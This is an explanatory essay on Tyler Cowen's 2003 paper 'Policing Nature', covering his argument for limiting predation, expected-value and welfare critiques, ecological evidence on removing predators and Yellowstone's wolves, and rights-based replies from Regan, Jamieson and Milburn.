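# Tyler Cowen's "Policing Nature": should humans restrain predators to protect prey?

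## What Cowen asked, what he proposed, and why he thought it could cost nothing

"Policing Nature" is a moral philosophy paper on predation by Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, published in the journal *Environmental Ethics* in the summer of 2003. Philosophers who write about animals mostly ask what people may do to them on farms and in laboratories. Cowen (2003) asked why, if humans should restrain their own treatment of animals and are themselves animals, they should not also restrain how other animals treat each other. He answered that they should, to a limited extent, and that governments should at least stop helping carnivores.

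"Policing nature" is Cowen's phrase for human action that limits the harm animals do to one another. It brings to mind wardens standing between lions and gazelles, and Cowen did consider sending policemen to the Serengeti, mainly to concede that they would prevent very little. He was after cheaper measures, such as ending a breeding programme or lifting a hunting ban. (A carnivore or predator, here, is any animal that lives by killing other animals.)

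### The question before 2003

Predation entered the debate as a way to mock animal rights. The English writer Henry Salt had argued for them in 1892, and in 1903 the Scottish philosopher David Ritchie replied that anyone who believed in them would have to protect weak animals from strong ones. He asked whether we must put blackbirds and thrushes to death for eating worms, or lock them up on a vegetarian diet until they starve. He assumed nobody could accept this and concluded that animals have no rights.

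Seventy years later, David Rosinger asked in earnest whether people have a responsibility to prevent the lion's slaughter of the gazelle. His letter appeared with Peter Singer's reply as *Food for Thought* (1973) in the *New York Review of Books*. Singer, whose essay on animal liberation had prompted the letter, was a utilitarian philosopher, meaning that he judged actions by the total well-being they produce. He advised leaving wildlife alone because, given the human record of trying to mould nature, he thought interference would more likely add to animal suffering than reduce it. His objection was to human competence, so he thought a particular interference would be right if people could be reasonably certain that it would greatly reduce killing and suffering in the long run.

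A small literature followed. In 1979, Stephen Clark answered Ritchie that the supposed duty to protect prey either does not follow from animal rights, follows only in the abstract, or is not absurd. In 1984, Steve Sapontzis argued that people should prevent predation whenever doing so would cause less suffering than it prevented, though Cowen thought Sapontzis later backed away from this. Tom Regan, the best-known defender of animal rights, wanted wildlife managers to let animals be. Cowen found that most biologists assumed nature should go unpoliced, and that the believers in animal rights he talked to dismissed the idea of policing it because it did not sound right.

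Cowen noticed that those believers tended to hold both that animal welfare counts and that people should presumptively leave nature alone. He thought these views were much less compatible than their holders supposed. The views reflect two traditions that people often treat as one. Animal ethics is mostly individualist, meaning that the welfare or rights of each animal carry moral weight. Much environmental ethics is holist, meaning that it chiefly values the species, the ecosystem or nature as a whole. A holist would probably say that a forest is better for regaining its lost predator, while an individualist would first need to know how the deer fare.

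### The premises

Cowen assumes individualism without trying to prove it, so his argument is for people who already give weight to individual animals. He adds that most plausible versions of holism also give them some weight. He leaves open whether animals matter because of their welfare or their rights, though he prefers a mixture in which large enough consequences can override rights.

Cowen only needs to give animals a small moral weight. They may count for far less than humans, or not at all. Some philosophers hold that morality consists of the terms that parties able to bargain with each other would accept, and on that view it may not apply between a tiger and a gazelle. Cowen takes this view seriously, but he reasons in expected value, the worth of an outcome multiplied by its probability. As long as there is some chance that the view is wrong, sparing the gazelle has an expected value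 above zero.

Cowen's argument also depends on the gazelle's death being bad even though nobody has done wrong. He supports this with the example of the Roman games. Most people feel that the Romans brought about something bad when they set animals to fight to the death. Cowen says that human involvement may make the slaughter worse, but only because the slaughter was already bad. One could object that the crowd is what repels us. The crowd probably explains part of the feeling, but it is harder to believe that it explains all of it, since then the animals' pain would add nothing to the case against the games.

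Cowen's last premise is that some policing is costless, meaning that it uses no human resources on balance. If a benefit is small and uncertain, we would normally ask how much human money and effort it deserves, which means comparing gazelles with schools and hospitals. Costless policing seems to make that comparison unnecessary, because any positive expected benefit is enough to justify it.

Cowen is concerned here with changes at the margin, that is, small departures from how things stand. He asks whether the world would be better with one fewer tiger or one fewer conservation grant, not whether it would be better with no tigers at all.

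### The proposals

The practical recommendations are scattered through the paper. Collected, they come to four:

- Governments should spend less on saving endangered carnivores.
- Hunting law should treat carnivores differently from other animals. The restrictions on killing them should be very weak by comparison, or perhaps disappear.
- Scientists who trap wild animals for laboratory experiments should be more willing to take the carnivore.
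- Where a policy harms carnivores as a side effect, as when developers clear land or ranchers drive off coyotes, officials should enter the harm as a benefit of the policy. The usual practice is to enter it as a cost.

Cowen's main example of free policing is tiger hunting. People hunt tigers already, would hunt them more if the law let them, and can sell what they kill. It is the ban that costs something. Every hunter who shoots a tiger polices nature without meaning to, and at a profit. English fox hunting, still legal when he wrote, paid for itself in the same way. (The accounting is a bit quick. A living tiger can earn money from visitors, and that lost income belongs in the sum.)

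Ending subsidies for predators costs even less. Florida had spent public money bringing in panthers from Texas and setting up breeding programmes to restore the genetic diversity of its dwindling panther population. India had set aside reserves where tigers and panthers could live and breed. Cowen thought governments could easily limit or end such programmes.

Cowen's reasoning may extend beyond carnivores. In course notes on the paper, *Tyler Cowen, Policing Nature, Env. Ethics (2003)*, the environmental philosopher Ned Hettinger points out that starvation and disease also kill wild animals painfully, and that people could supply food and medicine. Cowen partly anticipated this in a footnote, where he observes that human governments do much more than run police forces and asks whether people should also bring distributive justice to the animal kingdom if they could do it cheaply enough.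 He had found no literature on the question. The objection barely weakens his proposals, since a good reason to vaccinate deer would not justify subsidising panthers. But it does suggest that he focuses on predation partly because it looks like crime.

### Is free policing free of moral cost?

Near the end of the paper Cowen writes that perhaps predator-prey relations do not matter morally, but that in that case policing at zero cost does no harm. This is true if policing can only be good or neutral. It could also be wrong, and a person who acts on small chances has to count that chance as well. The full sum is:

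Net value = *pG* − *qL* − *c*

Here *p* is the chance that sparing prey matters, *G* is the gain if it does, *q* is the chance that policing is itself a wrong, *L* is the size of that wrong, and *c* is the cost in resources. If *p* = 0.1 and *G* = 100, the expected gain is 10. If killing tigers for this purpose has a 0.05 chance (*q*) of being a serious wrong, with *L* = 300, the expected loss is 15. Even if policing uses no resources (*c* = 0), its net value is −5, so it is still a mistake.

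The numbers are invented, and halving *L* turns the result into +2.5. They show that a resource cost of zero settles only one of the three terms. With the other figures as above, free policing has a net benefit only if *q* is below one in thirty. It is not obvious that anyone is justified in being that confident. Hettinger's notes record an intuition opposed to Cowen's, that it is worse to hunt predators than to hunt their prey.

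*L* would include the tiger's right not to be killed, if it has one, and whatever value there is in species or in wildness. It should not include the tiger's lost welfare, because if the gazelle's welfare matters then so does the tiger's, and *G* has to be the gain after subtracting the tiger's loss. Cowen partly addresses rights by arguing that if animals count for less than humans, the carnivore does too, so people should be less reluctant to stop it. But a discount that applies equally to tiger and gazelle shrinks *L* and *G* in the same proportion, so when *c* is zero it doesn't change the sign of the answer.

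A negative *c* can change the result. If tiger hunters make a profit worth 6 on the same scale, the net value rises from −5 to +1. That may be a reason to allow tiger hunting, but the net value is positive because of the hunters' profit rather than any benefit to the gazelles.

Some of the four proposals could pass this test while others fail. Most people think it worse to kill an animal than to decline to pay for its rescue, so *L* should be lower for cutting a subsidy than for opening a hunt, and cutting a subsidy also saves the state money. But the carnivores that receive public money are often endangered, and Cowen grants that people regard the death of the last members of a species as an especially great tragedy. A holist might therefore see cutting the panther programme as a very large loss, even if an individualist would see it as a small one. The safest application of his argument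 is probably declining to reintroduce a predator to a place it has left, provided no species is at stake, because nobody has to shoot anything.

### The distress of environmentalists

Cowen admits that a fairly simple utilitarian argument could defeat the case for policing. Policing may make environmentalists so unhappy that their unhappiness outweighs the good it does. He replies that this begs the question, because the dispute is about what attitude people should take towards policing.

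Cowen counts the tiger hunter's profit but leaves out the conservationist's distress, which is surprising for an economist. Economists usually take people's preferences as given, and cost-benefit analysis often includes what people would pay to keep a species from going extinct, even if they never expect to see it. Cowen seems to be choosing whose preferences to count.

There is a reasonable case for leaving the distress out. The distress comes from a moral belief, roughly that killing tigers is wrong, and the formula already accounts for the chance that the belief is true. Counting the distress as well might count the belief twice. And few people would want the unhappiness of bigots to weigh against a just reform. So it seems right to leave the distress out when deciding what attitude to have towards predators, but not when deciding whether a government should open a tiger hunt next year.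 The unhappiness would be real whether or not the belief is true, and someone using a marginal method, which takes nearly everything else as fixed, can hardly assume that public attitudes will have changed by then. Cowen uses "costless" to mean free of resource costs, but a utilitarian must also count unhappiness.

### What Cowen has said since

Cowen writes that he began the paper sharing the common feeling against policing nature and hoping to find "some clever twist" that would let him reject the idea. He failed to find one, and concluded that at some point the feeling needed revising.

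Fifteen years later he sounded less sure that the subject could be reasoned about at all. In Conversations with Tyler's *Rob Wiblin interviews Tyler on Stubborn Attachments* (2018), Wiblin, of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, asked whether humanity would take significant steps for wild animals within a thousand years. Cowen said he could not imagine it on any horizon. He noted that people already manage deer and might keep coyotes out of a national park, and he expected them to do more of this as they get richer, but he thought them largely indifferent. He called integrating the claims of nature with those of culture perhaps the fundamental problem of philosophy, and an insoluble one. He guessed that, however well anyone measures the bees, ethics will never settle whether the existence of another billion bees would be worth one person's continuing migraines.

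This does not necessarily undo the 2003 argument, which avoided weighing animals against humans by relying on policing that costs nothing. The argument still requires weighing tigers against gazelles, and it is unclear how far Cowen's doubt applies to that comparison, since he allowed in 2018 that comparing chimpanzees with humans might be possible.

Another answer in the interview weakens the tiger-hunting example more. Wiblin suggested that killing animals might turn out to be forbidden in the way murder is, and that people should abstain from it because of that chance. Cowen agreed, "as much as we can". People can very easily abstain from shooting tigers for profit, so by that reasoning *q* is above zero, and tiger hunting is a much worse example of free policing than a cancelled subsidy.

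He expressed a similar doubt to the philosopher William MacAskill in the Conversations with Tyler episode *William MacAskill on Effective Altruism, Moral Progress, and Cultural Innovation*. Cowen suggested that utilitarianism may be only a "mid-scale theory", which works for rent control and tariffs but handles questions as large as nature versus humans poorly.

The fullest later discussion is in the Conversations with Tyler episode *Peter Singer on Utilitarianism, Influence, and Controversial Ideas* (May 2023). Cowen restated the modest version of his view: no subsidies for carnivores as such, and no special enthusiasm for returning wolves to a national park. Singer called the 2003 paper "interesting, pioneering" and tended to agree with it. He thought that a predator's former presence in a place was not a sufficient reason to bring it back if people know that doing so will increase the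 suffering of its prey. This is consistent with his 1973 advice, because reintroducing a predator is itself an interference with wildlife, and someone who distrusts interference has no reason to favour it.

Singer was more hesitant about actively thwarting predators. Without them, prey might overpopulate and starve, or ruin the habitat of other sentient animals. He also could not say how much money the effort deserved. He thought there were easier ways to reduce the suffering of wild animals, and that the issue was nowhere near a top priority for reducing animal suffering.

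Cowen then raised a worry that is missing from his paper. If people treat predation as a moral concern but have to leave 99.9999 per cent of it in place, they might conclude that it is acceptable and start treating each other accordingly. Nature is so vast and fierce that people might adopt its morality. Singer answered that this would be a bad inference, because people fight nature's ways all the time and can regret what they cannot change. Cowen had introduced the worry as a fairly common fear, so he may have been testing Singer more than confessing a doubt. If the fear has any substance, though, arguing for policing in public has a drawback that would remain even if every measure on Cowen's list were free.

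The next year, in *My Conversation with the excellent Ami Vitale*, Cowen asked Vitale, a photographer, where she stood on the disagreement. He described animal welfare advocates as having less sympathy for predators and environmentalists as more inclined to leave nature alone. Vitale said she fell on both sides, and Cowen did not give his own view.

Singer and the philosopher Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek later had Cowen on their podcast, in an episode titled *TYLER COWEN thinks we should worry about wolves more than climate change*. The hosts chose that wording, and what seems to be the same conversation also appeared as Lives Well Lived's *TYLER COWEN: the future of humanity*, so the title is weak evidence that Cowen would rank wolves above climate change as a concern. In 2023 he made a narrower claim to Singer, that the return of wolves to a park should not strike anyone as especially desirable,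 though there might be some other reason to bring them back.

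## Does removing predators reduce suffering?

Cowen's utilitarian argument begins with the eagle, which kills hundreds of other animals over its life. Those deaths keep very few eagles alive. Cowen reasons that an eagle probably lowers total welfare unless its life is worth hundreds of others.

Cowen thinks predators can rarely be defended on the grounds that more intelligent animals count for more. Eagles, snakes, crocodiles and sharks all kill animals at least as intelligent as themselves. Even when a predator is more intelligent than its prey, the difference might not be large enough to outweigh the number of animals it kills.

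Predators may also benefit their prey by keeping numbers down or removing the weak. Cowen accepts this for some predators, but points out that many animals in Australia and on islands flourished until predators arrived. He adds that where predators do help, people might want to support them more, since there is no reason to assume that the natural balance is the best one for welfare. If slaughter is bad whoever arranges it, as he argued from the Roman games, then a balance is not good just because it is natural.

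Cowen's concession that some predators benefit their prey matters more than he seems to think. If they do, a general rule of counting harm to carnivores as a benefit will sometimes be wrong, because harming those predators can also harm their prey.

### Why counting kills is not enough

A vole that escapes an eagle will still die later of something else. Removing the eagle changes when and how voles die, and how many voles there are.

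In a stable population, yearly deaths equal yearly births, and the average lifespan follows from two numbers:

Average lifespan = population ÷ births per year

Take an invented herd of deer, before and after its wolves disappear:

| | With wolves | Without wolves |
|---|---|---|
| Deer | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Births per year | 300 | 300 |
| Deaths per year from wolves | 200 | 0 |
| Deaths per year from hunger, disease and other causes | 100 | 300 |
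| Average life | 3.3 years | 5 years |

With the wolves gone, just as many deer die each year as before. While the herd was growing, there were 500 fewer deaths than births in total, but that happens only once. The lasting changes are that the average deer lives 1.7 years longer and 200 deer a year die of hunger or disease instead of being killed by wolves.

To judge whether this is an improvement, let *w* be the value of a year of deer life with wolves around, leaving out the dying, and *w′* the value of a year without them. Let *h* be how bad a death from hunger or disease is, and *k* how bad a death from wolves is. The yearly change in the deer's welfare is:

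Change = 1,500*w′* − 1,000*w* − 200(*h* − *k*)

If the years are equally good and the deaths equally bad with or without wolves, the deer gain 500*w*. But crowding leaves deer hungrier, and if it makes each year a third less good, the whole gain disappears. The gain also disappears if starving rather than being eaten harms a deer as much as losing two and a half good years of life. And if a deer's ordinary year is bad on balance, giving deer more years makes things worse. But wolves also frighten deer, so a year without wolves might be better than a year with them.

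This calculation leaves out the wolves' own welfare. It also assumes that 1,500 deer have no more fawns a year than 1,000 did, which is plausible if underfed females breed less. If births rose in proportion to the herd, to 450 a year, the average lifespan would fall back to 3.3 years and 150 more deer would die each year.

### What wild animals die of

Predation is common. Hill, DeVault and Belant (2019), in *Cause‐specific mortality of the world’s terrestrial vertebrates*, pooled 1,114 studies in which researchers fitted animals with transmitters and tried to find every carcass. The studies covered 120,657 animals of 305 species, and researchers identified the cause of 42,755 deaths. Predators caused 55% of those deaths, and people directly caused 28%, including 17% through legal hunting. Predators caused about three-quarters of the natural deaths.

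North American studies supplied 85% of the sample, and researchers have mostly put transmitters on larger animals. Since small and young mammals are more likely to die from predation, the true share of deaths from predation could well be higher. The predators counted also range from wolves to feral cats, so the figure doesn't measure the effect of large carnivores alone.

The figure also doesn't show how many of the victims would otherwise have lived. Ecologists call a cause of death compensatory if removing it lets another cause take its place, and additive if removing it saves animals. Wild Animal Initiative's *How wild animals die* (2020) describes a classic experiment on mule deer in which researchers removed coyotes over the winter. Fewer deer died from predation, but more starved, and overall survival did not improve, which is close to the worst case for Cowen's argument.

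Cormorants on the Columbia River seem to have a similar effect. They pick out young steelhead in poor condition, which would probably have been among the first to die in their first winter at sea. Most predation probably falls between the two extremes. Wild Animal Initiative illustrates this with a model in which light predation mostly kills the old and sick, but as predation increases, it kills more healthy animals that would have survived.

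### What happens when people remove predators

Experiments provide more direct evidence, at least about prey numbers. *Predator manipulation experiments* (Salo, Banks and colleagues, 2010) combined 116 field experiments. In most of them, researchers removed predators or fenced them out. Prey populations ended up about 1.7 times as large on average, though this figure mixes counts of animals with measures of breeding success. The median experiment lasted three years and covered 2.5 square kilometres. Only 15% of the experiments on predatory mammals included large carnivores such as wolves.

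Salo and colleagues found no apparent effect on prey populations when researchers manipulated only birds of prey. This result comes from only about ten experiments, but it suggests that removing Cowen's eagle may add few animals to the prey population, even though the eagle kills hundreds.

The results for hoofed animals, the usual prey of wolves and tigers, are weaker. *Predator control may not increase ungulate populations in the future* (2021) pools 52 removal experiments and 10 natural ones. Across all measures, prey did 13% better on average without predators, but a new experiment could be expected to find anything from 34% worse to 93% better. Recruitment, the number of young that survive to join the herd, rose the most, by 44%. Adult survival rose by 5% and the number of animals by 13%, but both estimates are compatible with no effect or a harmful one. Weaker experiments in which prey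 did worse after predator removal were less likely to be published, so these averages may be too high.

If more fawns survive but the herd hardly grows, most of the additional animals must be dying or leaving somewhat later. That could still be a gain, since a year of life may be much better than a week. But none of these experiments measured how the prey fared while alive, and the deer example depended mostly on *w′*.

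Removing large predators may also allow smaller ones to increase. A team led by the ecologist Chris Wilmers reviewed more than 170 North American studies and found that large carnivores appear to suppress smaller ones by about 18% on average (UC Santa Cruz, *What happens to ecosystems when you restore iconic top predators?*, 2025). Where large carnivores returned and coyotes declined, pronghorn and red foxes benefited. The 18% figure comes from correlations, so it is less certain than an experimental result.

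In the Australian studies that *Not all predators are equal* combines, foxes increased where people controlled dingoes. Native mammals under 30 grams became scarcer, while those above 5.5 kilograms became more common.

Removing a large predator could increase the number of violent deaths if it saves some kangaroos but leaves more foxes eating small prey. A 30-kilogram kangaroo weighs as much as 1,500 mice of 20 grams each, so the same weight of prey can include far more animals. Giving more weight to more intelligent animals might reduce the loss, but a kangaroo would have to count more than 1,500 times as much as a mouse to outweigh that many mouse deaths.

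### What Yellowstone's wolves changed

Cowen used Yellowstone National Park as an example of policy going the wrong way, because rangers brought wolves back in the 1990s when, in his view, no impending ecological problem required it. Niño (2026), in *Yellowstone wolves now number 84, three decades after 41*, reports that the 41 wolves released in 1995 and 1996 had grown to a population of 84 by the end of 2025, and that researchers still disagree about the wolves' effects.

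The main dispute concerns a trophic cascade, a chain of effects that runs down the food web from predators to plants. Wolves kill elk, and elk eat young willows, so more wolves might mean more willows. Ripple, Beschta and colleagues argued in *The strength of the Yellowstone trophic cascade after wolf reintroduction* (2025) that this cascade was strong. Average willow height rose from 92 to 192 centimetres between 2001 and 2020, and they estimated that the willows' crown volume had grown by about 1,500%.

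MacNulty, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Flawed analysis invalidates claim of a strong Yellowstone trophic cascade*, replied that the second figure is largely the first one in another form. Ripple's team had calculated the volumes from height instead of measuring them. Their formula raises height to a power of about 3.25, so doubling the height increases the volume more than ninefold. The comparison also used mostly different plots, since only three of the 22 plots with measurements from 2020 had measurements from 2001. The critics added that hunters outside the park had also reduced the elk. The researchers who first analysed the height data had combined it with a field experiment and concluded that the cascade was fairly weak.

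In IFLScience's *Yellowstone's wolves and the controversy racking ecologists right now*, Ripple defends crown volume as an ecologically meaningful measure of plant size. That doesn't answer the criticism about the unmatched plots, and the critics seem to have the better argument about how strong the cascade was. A similar dispute about the park's trees began when MacNulty, Brice and colleagues (2025), in *Overstating trophic cascade strength following large carnivore restoration in Yellowstone*, criticised another study. They too accept that a cascade occurred, as ScienceAlert reports, but not that it was as strong as claimed.

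The whole argument is about plants, not the animal welfare that concerns Cowen. Taller willows give birds more places to nest, but their height doesn't show whether elk live better. According to UC Santa Cruz, it is also unclear how much of the decline in elk is due to wolves rather than other predators, competitors or drought.

Cowen's remark that no ecological problem required the wolves is doubtful. Ripple and colleagues describe decades in which elk browsing held back Yellowstone's woody plants, even though the government culled elk inside the park and hunters shot them along its northern boundary. People were therefore killing elk even when the park had no wolves, which may help Cowen's argument. A competent rifle shot is probably a better death than wolves or starvation, so someone who wants fewer wolves could propose more hunters in their place. But the benefit would then depend on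 continued elk hunting, and *Policing Nature* only discusses hunting carnivores.

### Is ignorance a reason to leave nature alone?

After thirty years of study, researchers have not settled how much one well-known group of wolves changed its ecosystem. This uncertainty gives some support to what Cowen calls the argument from ignorance, the objection that people understand ecosystems too poorly to police them without risking a catastrophe.

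Cowen replies that small steps, such as shooting one tiger or releasing one fewer wolf, are unlikely to have noticeable effects. Killing a tiger could set off a disaster through some long chain of events, he adds, but so could letting it kill a gazelle. People already alter water levels, soils and the climate, so the choice is between kinds of interference. Even a real ecological disturbance might be worth accepting, he argues, because the balance of nature is at most one good among many.

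Torres (2015) defends these answers in *The Case for Intervention in Nature on Behalf of Animals*. Torres adds that if we can't predict the results of intervening, we probably can't predict the results of holding back either, so a preference for holding back may be status quo bias, an irrational attachment to an option because it is the existing one.

Cowen and Torres are right that ignorance alone does not favour inaction. But the effects of removing predators may be more uncertain than the effects of leaving them. People have long observed forests with wolves and know roughly how those forests behave, whereas a forest that has just lost its wolves could develop in several ways. This wider spread of outcomes doesn't matter by itself to someone who maximises expected welfare, but it does matter if the bad surprises tend to be larger than the good ones, or if people cannot undo them.

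Evolution adapted animals to reproduce, not to fare well, so a change that disrupts their reproduction could raise or lower their welfare. This makes one argument for expecting bad surprises to be larger than good ones less persuasive to a utilitarian than to an ecologist. The argument is that species have adapted to each other, so a random change is more likely to break something than to improve it.

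The argument from irreversibility is stronger. Wilmers estimates that an ecosystem could take 50 to 100 years or more to recover after its lost carnivores are reintroduced. A government that keeps its tigers can still decide to remove them later, when people know more, but it has far fewer options once they are gone. This is a reason to keep carnivores from disappearing, but not a reason to release wolves somewhere now, since people can always do that later.

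Cowen's point about small steps is also weaker than it seems. Removing one wolf is safe because it changes almost nothing, so it also helps very few deer. Relaxing hunting laws in general might help many prey animals, but the effects of such a large change are uncertain. The best argument for small steps is that people could learn from them, but that would require better experiments than most of those done so far.

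Cowen's one large-scale example was Europe's wolves. He wrote that industrial Europe had essentially driven them to extinction, that they survived in Romania, Albania, Greece and parts of Yugoslavia, and that nobody missed them. His list was incomplete even in 2003, when Spain, Italy and Poland also had wolves. Wolves have since spread back over much of the continent, mostly on their own, and numbered more than 20,000 by the early 2020s. The carnivores whose subsidies he criticised have also increased. India officially estimated that it had about 1,400 tigers in 2006 and more than 3,000 in 2022, and Florida's panther population has grown from a few dozen in the early 1990s to between 120 and 230 adults.

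The panthers are still rare, so ending their programme would put the population at risk. European governments can easily decline to reintroduce an animal, but that achieves little when it arrives on its own. Wolves do this, and keeping them out would mean killing them.

### The animals that die young

Large carnivores cause only a small share of the deaths in nature. In 1995 the economist Yew-Kwang Ng argued that most species have far more offspring than can survive, a point the essayist Brian Tomasik took up in *Should We Intervene in Nature?* (2009). In a stable population, each breeding pair leaves on average two offspring that live to breed. If a frog lays 1,000 eggs a year for three years, about 2,998 of the 3,000 die before breeding.

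Ng originally concluded that suffering must exceed enjoyment in nature. In 2019 he and Zach Groff found an error in the model behind that conclusion, and their corrected version does not settle which is greater. Many animals certainly die very young, but how much those deaths matter depends on whether an egg or a day-old tadpole can feel anything.

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Cameron Meyer Shorb, who directs the research nonprofit Wild Animal Initiative, gave rough estimates of 88 billion wild mammals, 200 billion birds, 2 trillion reptiles and amphibians, and 10 trillion fish, more than a hundred times the number of mammals. Land arthropods, such as insects and spiders, may number 100,000 trillion, though nobody knows whether most of them are sentient.

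Many of these animals die from predation. Predators account for more than 95% of the documented deaths of young reptiles, according to Wild Animal Initiative. But a tadpole's predators are mostly fish, birds and insects, and a policy on tigers or wolves would do little to stop them. Any effect that policy had on tadpoles would probably come through side effects that nobody has measured.

Wild animal welfare researchers now spend much of their effort studying what wild animals' lives are like. Meyer Shorb described charts that follow a species through its life stages, recording how many young it has and when they die. Researchers want to add what the animals die of, how painful each cause of death is, and what an ordinary good day is like. They know least about fish, young amphibians and insects, partly because transmitters are too big for small bodies and radio signals travel badly under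 water.

The interventions under discussion look quite different from those Cowen listed. A government that pays farmers to plant trees could choose the kind of forest whose animals are likely to fare better. Meyer Shorb admitted not knowing which kind that is, and suggested starting with two forests that differ in only one important respect, such as how many mammals they support. Finland has already used edible bait to vaccinate foxes and raccoon dogs against rabies, though to protect people and livestock. Tomasik thinks that helping wildlife on a significant scale will take much more knowledge and technology than people have, and that advocates should meanwhile persuade others that wild animals' suffering matters.

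Wild Animal Initiative also mentions fertility control for pigeons. In the deer example, suppose the wolves have gone but managers use contraception to hold the herd at 1,000, with 200 births a year. The average deer still lives 5 years, but only 200 deer die each year instead of 300, and the herd is no more crowded than it was with wolves. But unlike hunting tigers for profit, giving contraceptives to deer costs money, so a government would have to decide how much the deer are worth.

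## Do prey have a claim to protection, and does wildness count against it?

Cowen's second argument for policing nature is based on rights. If each deer has a right not to be killed, then its being killed by a wolf matters whether or not deer as a group would fare better without wolves.

On the simplest view, a right gives its holder a protected sphere, and invading that sphere is presumptively wrong. Carnivores appear to invade their victims' spheres. Cowen admits that this does not settle what bystanders should do, since a theory can condemn aggression without requiring outsiders to help the victim. He claims only that if people can stop a violation without any downside, the world is better when they do.

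The argument in *Animal Rights Terrorism and Pacifism*, a 2018 post on the American Philosophical Association's blog, would support the stronger claim that if animals have rights as strong as human rights, they also have a right to defensive assistance, except where helping would invariably kill or gravely injure the helper. That exception excuses people from stepping between a lion and a zebra, but it would not excuse someone who could help the zebra just by not paying for more lions.

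Cowen thinks distance can weaken people's obligation to help wild animals, but unless the distance is infinite, they still have some reason to help when doing so requires no sacrifice. An owner stops the dog from biting the cat because the cat is the owner's pet, but this doesn't mean that the cat has a higher moral standing than a tiger in Siberia.

A very strict theory of rights does defeat the argument. It gives no weight to consequences, so someone who accepts it can believe that one animal should not violate another's rights and still deny that the world is better when people prevent the violation. Cowen concedes that this "will in fact stop the policing argument in its tracks", but notes that giving any weight to consequences revives the argument. The concession is larger than he makes it sound, because the best-known theory of animal rights comes close to being this strict.

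### Can a wolf violate a right?

That theory is Tom Regan's, from *The Case for Animal Rights* (1983). Regan argued that only moral agents, beings that can be held responsible for what they do, have duties. A wolf cannot weigh reasons impartially, so it has no duty to respect the sheep's rights and cannot violate them. In his view, people owe help to animals that others treat unjustly, but a wolf's attack on a sheep is not an injustice. Regan also wrote that the total suffering animals cause one another in the wild is not the concern of enlightened wildlife managers, in a passage quoted by Everett (2001) in *Environmental Ethics, Animal Welfarism, and the Problem of Predation*.

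As Palmer (2015) points out, someone who believes only in negative rights, such as the right not to be killed, can consistently believe that animals matter but that we don't owe them food, medical care or rescue.

Cowen thinks agency matters for punishment, which is why people now reject the medieval practice of putting a pig on trial for killing a child, but he does not think it matters for prevention. He notes that people stop a man who is killing others, by killing him if they must, even if he is totally insane. They would also stop a tornado that threatened many people, or many sentient animals if they could do so without giving anything up, although a tornado is not responsible for anything.

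The philosopher Dale Jamieson had made a similar point against Regan in 1990. In his example, a boulder rolls towards a man, and a passer-by can save him by shouting. In one version a woman pushed the boulder at him. In others she dislodged it with a step or a sneeze, a wolf dislodged it while stalking its prey, or a landslide set it moving. Regan's theory seems to require the passer-by to shout only when the woman pushed the boulder on purpose, but surely the passer-by should shout in every case.

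These examples show that people can have good reason to prevent a harm for which nobody is to blame. As Torres says, the question was whether people have duties, and nobody claimed that wolves do. But the examples don't show that the wolf violates the sheep's rights, any more than a tornado would. Cowen writes that a policy supported by both rights and utility may be hard to defeat, but if the tornado is the right comparison, the case for protecting the sheep rests only on utility, because it appeals to the sheep's welfare and not its rights.

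Regan replied to Jamieson in 2001 that he had described only what justice requires. His theory left room for a general duty of beneficence, a duty to help those in need, which could require shouting to warn the man about the boulder, and he accepted some of the blame for not having said so. This answers the boulder case but makes it harder to explain why the sheep gets no help, since its need is as great as the man's. It also makes consequences relevant, which is all that Cowen's argument requires.

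Regan explained the difference by appealing to competence. Wild animals, both predators and prey, have natural abilities that let them survive on their own, and young children do not. On his view, people respect those abilities by leaving wild animals alone. Competence explains why a child has a stronger claim to rescue than an adult deer, but not why people would also rescue an experienced mountaineer from a bear. It also doesn't cover a newborn fawn, which is hardly more able than a child to escape a predator. Competence therefore seems a poor reason to refuse a single rescue, though it seems a good reason not to run animals' lives for them.

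Everett improves on this by asking what each kind of creature needs to flourish. On this view, where no injustice is involved, people have a duty to assist a creature only if it ordinarily needs that kind of help to flourish. Humans of every age depend on one another for protection, so a mountain lion's human victim has a claim to rescue. Deer flourish as deer without human protection, and might not flourish if they had it.

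Ebert and Machan (2012), in *Innocent Threats and the Moral Problem of Carnivorous Animals*, reject Everett's approach and call it cynical to suggest that a wildebeest can flourish while a lion rips it to pieces. That is a little unfair to Everett, whose principle concerns the help that a kind of animal regularly needs. Fink (2005) raises a harder problem in *The Predation Argument*. Large cats preyed on people for most of human history, and still do in some places, yet nobody thinks this is a reason to leave a villager to a tiger. Even if Everett is right, the principle only limits a duty to rescue, and Cowen never said people had such a duty.

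### When people are responsible for the predator

Milburn (2015), in *Rabbits, stoats and the predator problem*, defends Regan differently, by asking whether a person is responsible for what the predator does. A wolf that kills a deer in remote woodland violates no rights, just as a falling tree would not. Zookeepers who put the deer in the wolf's enclosure violate the deer's rights. The owners of a cat that kills mice are partly responsible for the deaths, because the cat is part of human society and hunts successfully thanks to its owners.

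This also gives Milburn an answer to a case that critics have used against Regan, in which a toddler with a knife is about to cut his sleeping father's throat. Although the toddler cannot violate rights, whoever let him get the knife can, so the father has a claim to protection. This answer works only if someone is to blame. If a man is walking towards a deep pit through nobody's fault, Milburn accepts that it may be callous not to stop him, but denies that the man's rights require anyone to do so.

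Milburn argues that stopping a boulder interferes with no one who has rights, while stopping a wolf might violate the wolf's rights. So a person could have a duty to save a goat from a boulder but not from a wolf. The same reasoning applies to Cowen's tornado. Milburn deliberately leaves open whether people have other duties to wild animals. If Milburn is right, a believer in animal rights need not police nature, but it doesn't follow that policing is a mistake.

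Milburn's reasoning even helps Cowen in some cases. Milburn imagines an island where stoats and rabbits have lived together since the sea cut it off from the mainland. The rabbits have no claim against anyone, but they would have one against local people who had brought in the stoats to kill them. The rangers who released wolves at Yellowstone and a state that imports panthers look more like those local people than like bystanders.

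Milburn allows an exception for stoats rescued from a sadist who had captured them, since society owes them a home and the island may be the best one available. This exception is harder to extend to the wolves that rangers released in Yellowstone, most of which had been living free in Canada. Defenders of reintroduction could say that people owe something to the wolves they exterminated there, but those wolves had been dead for about seventy years.

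### How far the insane killer resembles a tiger

Cowen's killer and his tiger are both innocent threats, meaning they endanger others without being to blame. Ebert and Machan argue that such threats expose a weakness in Regan's theory. If an insane attacker cannot violate anyone's rights but keeps his own right not to be harmed, justice may forbid people to stop him by force, which Regan did not believe. If the attacker can violate rights, so can a lion, and people ought to regulate predation.

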